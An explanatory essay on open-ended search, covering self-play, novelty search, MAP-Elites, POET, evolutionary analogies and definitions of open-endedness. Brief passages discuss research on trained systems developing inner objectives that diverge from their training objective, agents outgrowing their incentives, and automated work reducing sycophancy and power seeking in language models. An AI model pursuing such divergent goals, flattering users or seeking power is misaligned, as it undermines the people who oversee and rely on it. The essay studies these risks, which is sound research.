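# Optimising without a fixed target: how open-ended search is judged and steered, and how it chooses successors

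## What does it mean to optimise without a fixed target?

Optimisation usually means searching for the best option according to some measure. Engineers optimise engines, firms optimise timetables, and much of machine learning consists of adjusting the numbers inside a model until a score stops improving. In all of these cases, somebody chooses the measure first. Some important processes have no such measure. Natural evolution produced eyes and brains without a specification for either. A program that learns a game by playing against itself has no opponent except its own latest version. Researchers have also begun to build AI systems that edit their own code, and a few of these replace the tests they use to choose between edits. A search that keeps producing new designs without a fixed target or a defined end is called open-ended search. It raises the practical problems of how to judge such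 a process and how to steer it.

### An ordinary case

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives a nail factory as an example of optimisation in engineering. One might rate the factory by how fast it makes nails relative to the cost of its inputs. That rating is an objective, a function that gives every candidate design a score. A design is one full set of choices about how fast the machines run, which wire to buy and how many people work a shift.

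Suppose the manager tries a different set of choices every week, which is search. She keeps the changes that raise the rating and drops the others, which is selection. If she also records past arrangements in a notebook, so that she can go back to the one from March and vary that instead of last week's, the notebook is an archive. And if she rates the factory by the same standard in December as in January, her objective is a fixed target, because she set it before the search started and doesn't change it until the search ends.

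Because the target is fixed, she can compare March's arrangement with October's, although the two never ran side by side, and say whether the year brought progress. She can do this even if the target is a bad one. Nails per pound spent is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what she cares about, and it leaves out whether the nails bend.

### Three ways to lack a fixed target

In natural evolution, nothing scores organisms. They vary, and only some leave descendants, which vary in turn. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes artificial worlds that work the same way, with survival and replication as the only goals. In Tierra, a system that Ray described in 1991, self-copying programs compete inside a shared computer memory. Ray put in one hand-written replicator. Parasites evolved from it, and then parasites of those parasites,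 without Ray specifying either. Novelty search also has no measure of quality. It keeps designs because they differ from earlier ones.

Self-play does have a score, but the score depends on which other designs are around. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write φ(v, w) for how well player v does against player w, with positive values for a win and negative ones for a loss. Training against a fixed opponent means looking for a v that raises φ(v, w) while w stays put, which is the nail factory again. Self-play puts the player's own current version in the place of w. A player ties with itself, so each step looks for a successor that satisfies

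φ(v_next, v_current) > ε

for some small margin ε. Then the successor becomes the opponent, and every success changes the test. In the words of Balduzzi and colleagues, self-play "poses and masters a sequence of objectives".

A search can also have a definite score and replace it partway through. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents edit their own code, and applied it to tasks such as writing scientific papers, for which no benchmark exists. A second AI agent, the reviewer, accepts or rejects the papers, and this verdict is the writer's score. The reviewer stays frozen for a period called an epoch, while the search also produces rival reviewers. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the reviewer if it agrees better with a held-out set of known accept-or-reject decisions, and the system then deletes every score that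 depended on the old reviewer. The writers therefore have a fixed target only within an epoch, and Iacob and colleagues name only a best writer per epoch. The reviewers have a fixed target throughout, because the held-out decisions serve as an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers.

The factory optimises one function f(x), where x is the design. Self-play optimises f(x, P), where P is the set of opponents present at the time. The paper writers face f₁(x), then f₂(x), and so on. An organism either survives and reproduces or doesn't, and what that requires changes with the climate and the organisms around it. Those organisms are also evolving, so natural evolution has some of the same problem as self-play.

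### Hopes, incentives and what the agents want

People who set up a search without a fixed target still want something from it. Ecoffet and colleagues separate three levels. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter hopes for, which implicitly includes nobody getting hurt. The *explicit incentive* is the pressure the algorithm actually applies. *Agent incentives* are what the resulting agents pursue, if the search produces agents that can learn. The scheme partly adapts earlier work, including Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, stud ​ies how a training process with one objective can produce a neural network that runs its own optimisation with a different objective. This inner objective determines the network's behaviour.

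In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is close to the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that in open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a speculative hypothesis about what kind of pressure might lead to the hoped-for result, along with many others. The experimenter therefore has less direct control, more like that of an economic regulator than a product designer.

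Their main example is evolution, which they treat as if someone had set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence. Evolution explicitly rewards only survival and reproduction, yet it produced intelligence in one branch of life. The intelligent agents that resulted don't pursue only survival and reproduction. They also feel hunger and sexual desire, which led their ancestors to eat and breed. These drives are proxies for survival and reproduction, and in new surroundings they no longer reliably lead to either. For example, people use birth control, and in rich countries more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

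In their paper on safety, Ecoffet and colleagues say it may sometimes be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentive that produced them, because much of what people value on reflection, including love, justice and creativity, would disappear if humans did nothing but maximise reproduction. This offers a designer little reassurance, since the humans who judge that the divergence turned out well are themselves products of the evolutionary search. Evolution had no experimenter for humans to disappoint, whereas an AI system could disappoint its builder.

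Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the same analogy, with a taste for sugar as the proxy, but reach a more worried conclusion. They argue that if a system has no fixed, explicit objective, alignment cannot consist of matching its behaviour to a reward that somebody wrote down, and a check that the system passes today may not hold for what it produces later. They also write that evolution optimises inclusive fitness, which is roughly an organism's own reproduction plus its effect on its relatives' reproduction. This is a common way to talk, but whether it is true depends on what one means by optimising.

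### Is it optimisation at all?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure. Take all the outcomes that could have happened, and count those at least as good as the one that did. Then

power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good)

With 20 bits of optimisation, a process can hit a target of one in a million. A companion essay, *Optimization* (2008), applies the idea to a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a car, so the Corolla is highly optimised. It still isn't optimal, because better cars are possible.

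The calculation needs a way of counting outcomes and a preference ordering, which ranks them from worse to better. The ranking doesn't have to be written down, because Yudkowsky allows an observer to infer it from behaviour, provided that the inferred preferences improve predictions by more than they complicate the description. A process can therefore optimise without a stated target. Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimisation process, though a stupid one by the standards of human engineers because it uses so much time and material.

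Yudkowsky makes an exception for cycles. Suppose that gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. A score F that agreed with all three results would need F(A) > F(B) > F(C) > F(A), which is impossible. Without a consistent ranking there is nothing to measure the system against, and Yudkowsky concludes that one cannot interpret it as optimising while it cycles, unless the states it passes through are valuable in themselves. A reader's comment on the essay points out that some cycles are only apparent. A prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a good book every few hours will not pick the same thing each time, even though his preferences are consistent. That reply works when the observer has left something out of the description, such as how hungry the prisoner is, but not when the system still cycles under a complete description.

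For self-play the verdict depends on the game. In some games every player v has a rating f(v), and results follow the difference in ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

If a single rating f captures how strong each player is, the choice of opponent makes no difference to which player is best, as Balduzzi and colleagues note. Self-play then increases f even if nobody knows what f is, so f is an implicit fixed target. Where results can run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, no such f exists, and a long series of wins may amount to no improvement.

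Another commenter noticed that the measure also takes the space of possible outcomes as given, while some processes change what is possible as they go. Yudkowsky answered that new means can serve old ends. For example, people who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes want what the candle-maker wanted. This seems right for people lighting their homes, but it assumes there is an old end, and whether a process without a fixed target has one is the question at issue.

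Flint defines optimisation without referring to preferences. He calls a system optimising if it tends to move from a broad range of starting states, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. A program that computes the square root of two by repeated correction qualifies, because it still arrives at 1.414 if someone overwrites its current guess mid-run. A building site with its crew also qualifies, because the crew will put back a wall that somebody removes overnight. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

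It is unclear whether evolution counts as an optimising system in Flint's sense. Flint calls a growing tree an optimising system but sets natural selection aside, because it may have produced the tree but doesn't drive its growth. Elsewhere he refers to "the optimizing system of life on Earth" without naming its target states. His own reasoning about a bottle cap rules out survival as the target. The cap keeps water inside the bottle, but the water was already there, and staying in a set of states is not the same as converging on it. If the target is something more specific, such as intelligent life, the question is whether evolution would reach it again after a disturbance. Stephen Jay Gould argued that evolution probably would not reach human-level intelligence on a second run, and Ecoffet and colleagues find no straightforward answer in the evidence so far.

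The two definitions can disagree about self-play. Flint accepts a loop of states as a target if the system settles into it stably. If training falls into the same small loop of strategies from almost any start, and returns there after a disturbance, he would have to call it optimising, but Yudkowsky would not. When rock, paper and scissors are the only strategies available, the loop includes all of them, so it fails Flint's definition for the same reason as the bottle cap. Self-play that improves without limit fits his definition less well, though he does count a person trying to get rich, whose bank balance has no upper bound. A fully open-ended search is the hard case. On a common definition, its products must keep surprising an observer who has stopped learning, and it is difficult to see how a process could do that while settling into a small set of states.

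### Better at every step, and no better overall

The trouble with cycles has been observed in yeast. In *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020) studied some 600 populations that had evolved for 1,000 generations in a rich glucose medium. In one population, a clone from generation 1,000 lost in direct competition with its own ancestor. The researchers found that a new type had swept through that population and replaced the others four times. A clone from generation 335 came after the first sweep, which had fixed three mutations in the nuclear genome, and the final clone came after three more sweeps and ten more such mutations. Each new type outcompeted those present at the time, yet the last one lost to the original ancestor. Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, take the result as confirmation that natural selection can sometimes reduce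 fitness.

This is one population out of about 600, so it shows what can happen but not how often. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) gives some idea of how often the conditions for it arise. If fitness were a single number for each strain, the advantage of strain i over strain j would equal i's advantage over a third strain k minus j's advantage over k. In several combinations of strains it did not, and the discrepancy was typically around 20 per cent in either direction. One number per strain is therefore not enough to predict which strain wins, although a discrepancy of that size need not produce a cycle, because the ranking can stay the same.

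A population's mean fitness can fall under selection when the success of a type depends on how common it is, or when recombination reshuffles several genes at once, according to the review *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (2023). Biologists had earlier come to think of selection as a force that maximises fitness because of R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem", which equates the increase in a population's mean fitness with its genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance is never negative, the theorem seemed to imply that populations always become better adapted.

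Evolution can still optimise something in particular. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) says it is unclear what evolution implies about optimisation in general, and proposes treating each claim of optimisation as a hypothesis about a specific quantity. Anyone making such a claim must define the quantity exactly, explain what limits it, and derive predictions that an experiment could contradict. Photon counting in vision meets this standard, because physics leaves the visual system very little room to do better. That claim covers one quantity in one kind of organ, so it can be true even if the species as a whole maximises nothing.

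## Why search without an objective at all?

From 2008 onwards, the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued that the usual method of rewarding whatever comes closer to a goal often fails on hard problems, and that a search which ignores the goal can reach it more often. They later made this case to a general audience in a book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Their experiments show that an objective can badly misdirect a search, but it is much less clear whether people or machines should therefore give up objectives.

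### Stepping stones and deception

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder the more one pulls. A score for how close the fingers are to being free would favour pulling, which doesn't free them. To escape, one must first push the fingers together, which would lower the score. The push is a stepping stone, something of little value by current standards that later leads to something valuable.

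Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if following the score leads to dead ends. A dead end, or local optimum, is a design that scores better than every small variation on it, although better designs exist elsewhere. Suppose a two-legged robot earns points for the distance it covers. Early on, a robot that lunges forward and falls scores higher than one that falls while clumsily swinging its legs, because the lunge carries it further. Selection therefore removes the leg-swinging that walking requires.

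Lehman and Stanley (2011) suspect that the objective is usually a poor guide to solving a hard problem. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* states that "Most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." The further away a goal is, the less its early precursors look like it. Humans descend from flatworms, but scoring flatworms by their resemblance to humans would not have shown which ones to keep. Similarly, Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the potential of deep neural networks was unclear to AI researchers for many years.

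Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve in a reasonable time, so following the score fails on deceptive problems by definition. The substantive claim is that ambitious problems are usually deceptive.

Some of their evidence for that comes from Picbreeder, a website where users breed pictures. The site generates variations on a picture, the user picks the ones she likes, and anyone can continue from a picture someone else has published. Users have bred recognisable faces, cars and butterflies. Picbreeder keeps every picture's ancestry, and the close ancestors of a recognisable picture usually don't look like the object it shows. When Woolley and Stanley set finished pictures as targets for the algorithm Picbreeder uses, it could not effectively evolve them again.

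The comparison is a little uneven, because the algorithm had to find one particular picture, which is harder than finding any recognisable picture, as the users between them had to do. Picbreeder also has many objectives, since every user has her own taste, but no shared one. Still, the ancestries are good evidence that resemblance to a car is a poor guide to which picture to breed from if one wants a car.

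### How novelty search works

If nobody can recognise the stepping stones in advance, one option is to keep anything that is new. Novelty then serves as a proxy for being a stepping stone. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, turned this into an algorithm:

1. The experimenter chooses a way to describe behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, this could be the coordinates of the spot where it ends up.
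2. The program tries out each new candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and the archive, and takes the average distance to them.
4. The candidates with the largest averages become parents of new candidates.
5. A candidate whose average exceeds a threshold also enters the archive.

The average in step 3 is the novelty score:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

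Here x is the candidate and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. With k = 3 and neighbours at distances of 2, 3 and 7, the score is their average, 4. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15. Their threshold for entering the archive started at 3.0. It fell by 5 per cent if 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and rose by 20 per cent if more than four candidates were added in the same number of evaluations. The archive makes the search less likely to return to old behaviours and be rewarded for them again.

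Novelty search tries to raise a score, but it has no fixed target. Lehman and Stanley argue that an objective in the usual sense describes where a search should go, whereas novelty favours no particular place. Balduzzi and colleagues likewise note that the target in novelty search keeps changing, so it cannot be reduced to a fixed objective. The novelty score has the form f(x, P), as in self-play, with the population and archive in place of the opponents. It doesn't measure closeness to the goal. The program uses the goal only to check whether a candidate has reached it and the search can stop.

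### The maze experiments

The first test used a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. The robot had 400 time steps to get within five units of the goal. The networks came from NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small networks and gradually adds connections. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with three ways of choosing parents: by novelty, by closeness to the goal at the end of the run, and at random. Each run lasted up to 250,000 evaluations. *Abandoning Objectives* repeats the figures and adds a version of the hard maze without two of its outer walls.

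| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the closeness score about 56,000. The hard maze has dead ends that are close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall. On that maze, choosing parents by closeness did no better than choosing them at random. According to Lehman and Stanley, Mouret replicated the maze results in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. In his experiments, novelty alone reached solutions fastest, and novelty combined with closeness reached more exact ones.

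Lehman and Stanley blame the pursuit of the objective itself, but their comparison shows only that one particular score for reaching the goal failed. That score measured distance in a straight line, through the walls. If it had measured distance along the corridors, the dead ends would have scored badly and the closeness search would probably have done well. They have a good answer, which is that writing the better score requires already knowing the route. Although someone can draw the route through a maze, nobody can list the steps that lead to a machine as capable as a human.

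Novelty search had no clear advantage in the open maze. With two walls gone, the robot could wander into the empty space outside, where it could always find a new place to stop without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search succeeded in 5 runs out of 100 and objective-based search in 2, which isn't a significant difference. The experiments show that an objective can mislead, but not that searching without one is better in general. Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better". They cite the no-free-lunch theorems against any universal cure for deception, and those theorems apply equally to novelty search.

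Two further experiments tested whether the hard maze was a special case. In one, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes and ran each method ten times on each, this time evolving small programs instead of networks. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than the closeness score or random selection. All three did worse as the shortest route grew longer, and none was reliable on more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route exceeded 80 steps. Novelty search therefore also failed on ambitious goals, although it coped with longer routes than the other two methods.

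The other experiment used a simulated two-legged robot with 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for selection by distance. Its best walker walked 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8. Novelty search used more information, because its description of behaviour included the robot's position at every second, while the distance score used only the end point. Lehman and Stanley defend this by arguing that a distance score could not have used the extra data without favouring one style of walking.

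### Who decides what counts as different?

In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the place where it stops, and the goal is also a place. A search that spreads its stopping points over an enclosed floor will eventually reach the goal. The experimenter hasn't specified where the goal is, but she has given the search a large hint by describing behaviour in the same terms as the goal. If she had described behaviour by the number of left turns, the same algorithm would have produced robots that made different numbers of left turns, and I see no reason to expect that to solve the maze.

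Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the description of behaviour biases the search, and they tested how much. They laid a grid over the hard maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Even a four-by-four grid, which allows only 16 behaviours, led to solutions, although it took about three times as many evaluations. They then described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in opposite corners could count as the same. The number of successful runs fell to 11 out of 40. The description can evidently be crude, as long as it distinguishes behaviours that lead to different places. Identifying those behaviours requires some understanding of the problem, and usually of what one wants from it.

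Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, write that novelty search also does not work well when the behaviour space is very large. Lehman and Stanley found no significant loss in performance when they recorded a robot's position 200 times per run, describing its behaviour with 400 numbers. Both can be true if the number of dimensions matters less than how easily behaviours can differ in useless ways. In an enclosed maze, walls limit what a robot can do, however finely its behaviour is recorded. In the open maze, novelty search mostly failed even though each robot's behaviour was described by only two numbers.

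Checkers is a harder test of the idea. A beginner always loses to a world-class opponent, so a score for winning gives no guidance. Lehman and Stanley suggest that novelty search could find a different way to lose each time, until it runs out of ways to lose and finds a way to win. But there are an enormous number of ways to lose at checkers, and Lehman and Stanley don't estimate how long this would take. Balduzzi and colleagues, by contrast, want diversity in games only where it affects results, and say they have no interest in agents that "lose in new and surprising ways".

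### Bringing the score back

Researchers soon combined novelty with performance. Quality-diversity methods look for many different designs that are each good of their kind. In MAP-Elites, the best-known of them, the user chooses a performance score and a few features. In Mouret and Clune's robot example, the score is speed and the features are height and weight. Dividing each feature into ten bands would give a map of 100 cells, and the algorithm would look for the fastest robot in each cell.

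The algorithm starts with some random robot designs and puts each into the cell that matches its height and weight. Then it picks a filled cell at random, makes a changed copy of the design there, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. If the cell that matches the copy's height and weight is empty or holds a slower design, the copy goes there. Otherwise the algorithm discards it. A tall, slow design therefore never competes with a short, fast one, and it stays available as a parent.

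The map preserves stepping stones without requiring anyone to identify them. A changed copy of a heavy robot may be the best light one, which researchers call goal switching. Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites often finds a better overall solution than algorithms that search only for the best one, though they describe their data as preliminary. The user's preferences now affect the search through both the score and the features.

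MAP-Elites works on a fixed problem, but *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) changes the problems as well. POET keeps a collection of pairs, each consisting of an obstacle course and a neural network that controls a two-legged walker on it. It makes new courses by adding gaps, stumps or rough ground to old ones, and keeps those that seem solvable with some further training. It trains each network on its own course. It occasionally tests networks on other courses too, and replaces a course's current network if another does better.

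Wang and colleagues then took difficult courses that POET had solved and trained new networks on them from scratch. Direct training failed on many of them, as did a curriculum that started with easy ground and gradually built up to the same course. Transfers between courses were essential to POET's success, which suggests that useful practice for a course often came from other courses that a teacher aiming at it would not have chosen.

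The comparison used only courses that POET had invented and solved, so it leaves out any that POET would have failed. It shows that an indirect route can produce skills that direct training misses, but not that POET could master a course someone else had chosen beforehand. POET also uses objectives, because each network trains on an ordinary score for its current course. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, says that the original system still had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation.

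Combining performance and novelty has since become common. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) describes a standard version in which the search maximises a weighted sum of the two. The performance term keeps the search near good designs, and the novelty term helps it leave dead ends.

### Does novelty help language models search?

The original experiments relied on random changes to small networks. Many recent searches instead use a language model to propose the next candidate, and its proposals already lean somewhat towards good candidates. This could make novelty less useful.

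*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models on eight tasks, including finding short routes between cities and writing rules for packing boxes. Each run had 30 generations of ten candidates, which the model produced from prompts containing some of the best solutions so far. The study measured each candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier one. Average novelty had no significant relationship with the final result. Runs that more often improved on their own best solution, usually by a small amount, tended to end with better results. Novelty made such improvements more likely only when the candidates stayed close together around good solutions.

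This counts against the idea that more novelty is generally better, but it is only indirect evidence about Lehman and Stanley's claim. The program always selected parents by score, and Zhang and colleagues measured novelty without rewarding it. The tasks may also not have been deceptive, in which case Lehman and Stanley would expect selecting by score to work. The study's models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were well behind the best available by the time it came out.

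*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a more direct experiment. AI researchers proposed and tested methods to reduce two kinds of bad behaviour in language models, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power seeking. In some runs, a proposal could go ahead only if a second model with web search rated it surprising enough. This filter improved the score on sycophancy and left it unchanged on power seeking. With only two tasks, this is modest evidence that requiring novelty can help, or at least need not hurt. The objective stayed in place throughout, so the result supports adding novelty to an objective but provides little evidence about dropping the objective. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which cites Lehman and Stanley, tests a related idea by comparing self-modifying coding agents with and without an archive of their predecessors.

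### Would a planner do better?

None of the searches in the maze experiments could plan. Each made a small change, measured the result, then made another. A person in a finger trap can work out that she must push her fingers inward before she can pull them out. Pushing inward is a sub-goal that differs from her goal, but she does it to free her fingers, so she never has to abandon the goal.

A planner also has reason to seek novelty as a means to a fixed end. If it doesn't know the layout of a maze, exploring a new corridor may teach it something that helps it get out. An agent with a stable goal can run a novelty search if that is the best way to solve its problem, so Lehman and Stanley's results don't show that such agents will lose out to agents that simply chase whatever is new. Lehman and Stanley themselves used novelty search because they wanted a robot that could solve a maze.

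One reply is that a planner needs the right sub-goals, and the original argument was that nobody knows them for ambitious goals. Exploring for information doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because the planner has to guess which information will matter. Planning therefore has the clearest advantage on problems like the finger trap, where a little thought reveals the stepping stone, and the weakest on problems like inventing a new kind of intelligence.

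The second reply is that planning takes computation, and when computation is limited, a search that tries many things with little computation each may beat one that tries a few well-chosen things. An agent also may not be able to keep a more powerful search working for its own ends indefinitely, so saying that it can simply use one may assume too much. Lehman and Stanley's experiments can't settle this, because they compared novelty search only with searches that also couldn't plan. A fair test would give a planner and a novelty search the same amount of computation, on a problem where the experimenter doesn't know the route to a solution either.

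## How can progress be measured when there is no goal to measure it against?

Lehman and Stanley could compare their searches by counting the runs that reached each maze's exit. When a search has no such goal, progress can mean either that it is still producing new things or that its products are getting better.

Novelty and improvement don't always occur together. The yeast population whose last clone lost to its own ancestor had kept producing novelty, with new types taking over four times. A chess student who works through a manual improves every week but finds nothing that chess players didn't already know. Researchers in artificial life, who build evolving systems in software, have mostly tried to measure novelty. AI developers care more about improvement, which they measure with tests.

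### A definition based on surprise

"New" has to mean more than "different from before", because every frame of static on an untuned television differs from the last. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition meant to exclude the static. It uses an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as organisms, game strategies or research papers. After seeing the artifacts up to time t, she predicts the one at a later time T. Her expected loss, ℓ(t, T), is how far off she will be on average. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions.

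Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Novelty means that, whatever the observer has learned, some later artifact will be harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more past artifacts always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

The simplest loss that meets both conditions is ℓ(t, T) = T − t:

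| | T = 5 | T = 6 | T = 7 | T = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen up to t = 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Seen up to t = 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Seen up to t = 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The loss rises along every row, which is novelty, and falls down every column, which is learnability.

Two noisy televisions fail one condition each. The first shows uniform random noise. The observer gradually learns the distribution of the noise, but after that, later frames are no harder to predict than the next one, so novelty fails. On the second television, somebody keeps switching to a channel with an arbitrary new distribution. Each switch may surprise the observer, but having watched the earlier channels doesn't help her predict the next one, so learnability fails.

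Hughes and colleagues want learnability to guarantee that the novelty is meaningful to the observer, but the toy loss shows that it doesn't quite do this. Suppose a drunk tosses a coin every second to decide whether to step left or right, and the artifacts are his positions. The best prediction of his position at time T is his position at time t, and the average squared error of that prediction is exactly T − t. His walk therefore counts as open-ended, although he is only wandering and any stretch of the walk would look much the same in reverse. Hughes and colleagues mention that in practice one might subtract an estimate of pure randomness from the loss. That would exclude the walk, because its loss is entirely due to randomness. The definition as written doesn't include this correction, so it doesn't distinguish invention from random drift.

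### AlphaGo, AdA and their observers

The paper's first example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Its artifacts are the successive versions of its strategy during training. They are novel to human experts because they win with moves that a professional would rarely choose. They are also learnable, because people who study AlphaGo's play win more often against it. But later versions can still beat a person who has learned from the earlier ones.

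The second example is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Training favours the variants from which the agent can learn most, so its skills build up in an order that a human can follow. But the novelty begins to level off after about a month of training, because the richness of the task space and the size of the agent's network are limited. Hughes and colleagues call AdA finitely open-ended, up to about that point. They expect POET, the system that evolves obstacle courses together with walkers, to stop producing novelty as well, once its walkers can handle every terrain that its encoding can describe.

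The paper argues from published results and doesn't calculate a loss for either system. Its claim about AlphaGo can hold only for a limited period, because Go has finitely many positions and no program can keep finding new strategies for it forever. The definition also doesn't mention winning, which is much of what makes AlphaGo impressive.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Someone who knew perfect play, and judged each version by its win rate against her own strategy, would never find AlphaGo's successors novel. An average club player would find them novel at first but would eventually stop learning from their moves. The observer's memory also matters, because a person who reads ever more advanced Wikipedia articles will eventually forget what a derivative is. The article on the chain rule then becomes harder again, so the learnability condition no longer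 holds.

Hughes and colleagues don't regard this dependence on the observer as a defect. They argue that once the observer is fixed, an experiment can test whether a system is open-ended, for example by asking people to predict what it will do next. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if being reasonable means that their predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. No person or computer can carry out that method exactly, so it won't settle many disagreements between actual observers.

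The choice of loss is just as important, because it decides which features of an artifact count. A reader who predicted a laboratory's papers and scored her predictions on the fonts would reach a different verdict from one who scored them on the results. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss without knowledge of the system, so that she can't ignore its products and judge something she made up. This requirement still leaves the choice of loss open. Novelty search has the same problem, since somebody has to choose how to describe behaviour.

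### What the definition lets through

A system that designed ever more ingenious computer viruses would be open-ended, provided that each virus made sense in light of the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues warn that open-ended systems could create dual-use dangers, and they treat safety as a further requirement for any system worth building. They also worry that such systems could be useless, since a search through all of mathematics might end up producing obscure theorems.

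Learnability offers some protection, though people can understand a design and still be harmed by it. If humans are the observers, a system by definition stops being open-ended once they can no longer understand what it produces. Hughes and colleagues therefore want human observers to take precedence over AI observers, which might have better memories and still find the system learnable long after people no longer could.

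A search can also surprise experts for years and still miss something elementary. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. So a long run of new and intelligible strategies doesn't mean that the search has covered the game.

### Other ways to detect novelty

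*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier, less demanding definition. An observer considers a process open-ended if, after any time t, it will eventually produce something new to her. The number of distinct products therefore has no upper limit, because there is always at least one more to come. This excludes an agent that rotates among a fixed set of strategies, even if it never stops switching between them.

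The definition from Sigaud and colleagues doesn't exclude counting. A process that outputs 1, 2, 3 and so on never repeats itself, so a naive observer would have to call it open-ended. It isn't open-ended under the definition from Hughes and colleagues, because an observer who has worked out the rule is never surprised again. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer two remedies. The observer can be stricter about what she accepts as new, or the definition can require new kinds of goal as well as new goals. For example, a robot that tries to run faster and faster is setting new goals of the same kind, and taking up juggling would give it a new kind. Stepney and Beslon (2016), in *Open-Endedness*, report a similar grading of novelty into variation, innovation and emergence. Requiring new kinds of goal doesn't remove the difficulty, because a process could also generate an endless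 series of trivial new kinds.

No experiment can establish that a process meets the definition, because one would have to wait forever, as Sigaud and colleagues note. An experiment cannot show that a process fails it either, because something new may follow a long quiet period. The novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues has the same problem. Their learnability condition can fail within a finite run, and will do so rather easily, because a single exception violates it. They suggest a weaker version in which exceptions only have to be improbable.

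One way to avoid the waiting is to inspect how a system works instead of what it produces. In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) proposed four conditions. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and their evolution must create new ways of meeting it. They must make their own decisions about how to interact with the world. The way the system encodes them must not limit how complex they can become. AdA and POET both fail to meet something like this last condition, since AdA's bounded task space and POET's bounded terrain encoding bring them to a stop.

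Soros and Stanley offer these as necessary conditions, so a system could satisfy all of them and still stagnate. *The Importance of Open-Endedness* (Taylor, 2020) responds to a paper by Hintze, who built a simple evolving program and claimed that it met every requirement anyone had proposed. Hintze concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly and give up the wider quest for open-endedness. If he was right about his program, one could equally conclude that the requirements were too weak.

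The oldest of these approaches measures what survives. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, gave each component of an evolving system, such as a gene variant, a counter that goes up for as long as the component stays in use. Useless variants usually vanish quickly, so a high count suggests that selection is keeping the variant. Some useless variants last a long time by luck, so researchers also run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system with the same births and mutations in which chance alone decides who survives. If no variant in the shadow lasts longer than 200 generations, a variant that passes 200 in the real system probably does something useful. If new variants keep passing that threshold, this is evidence that the system is still producing adaptations.

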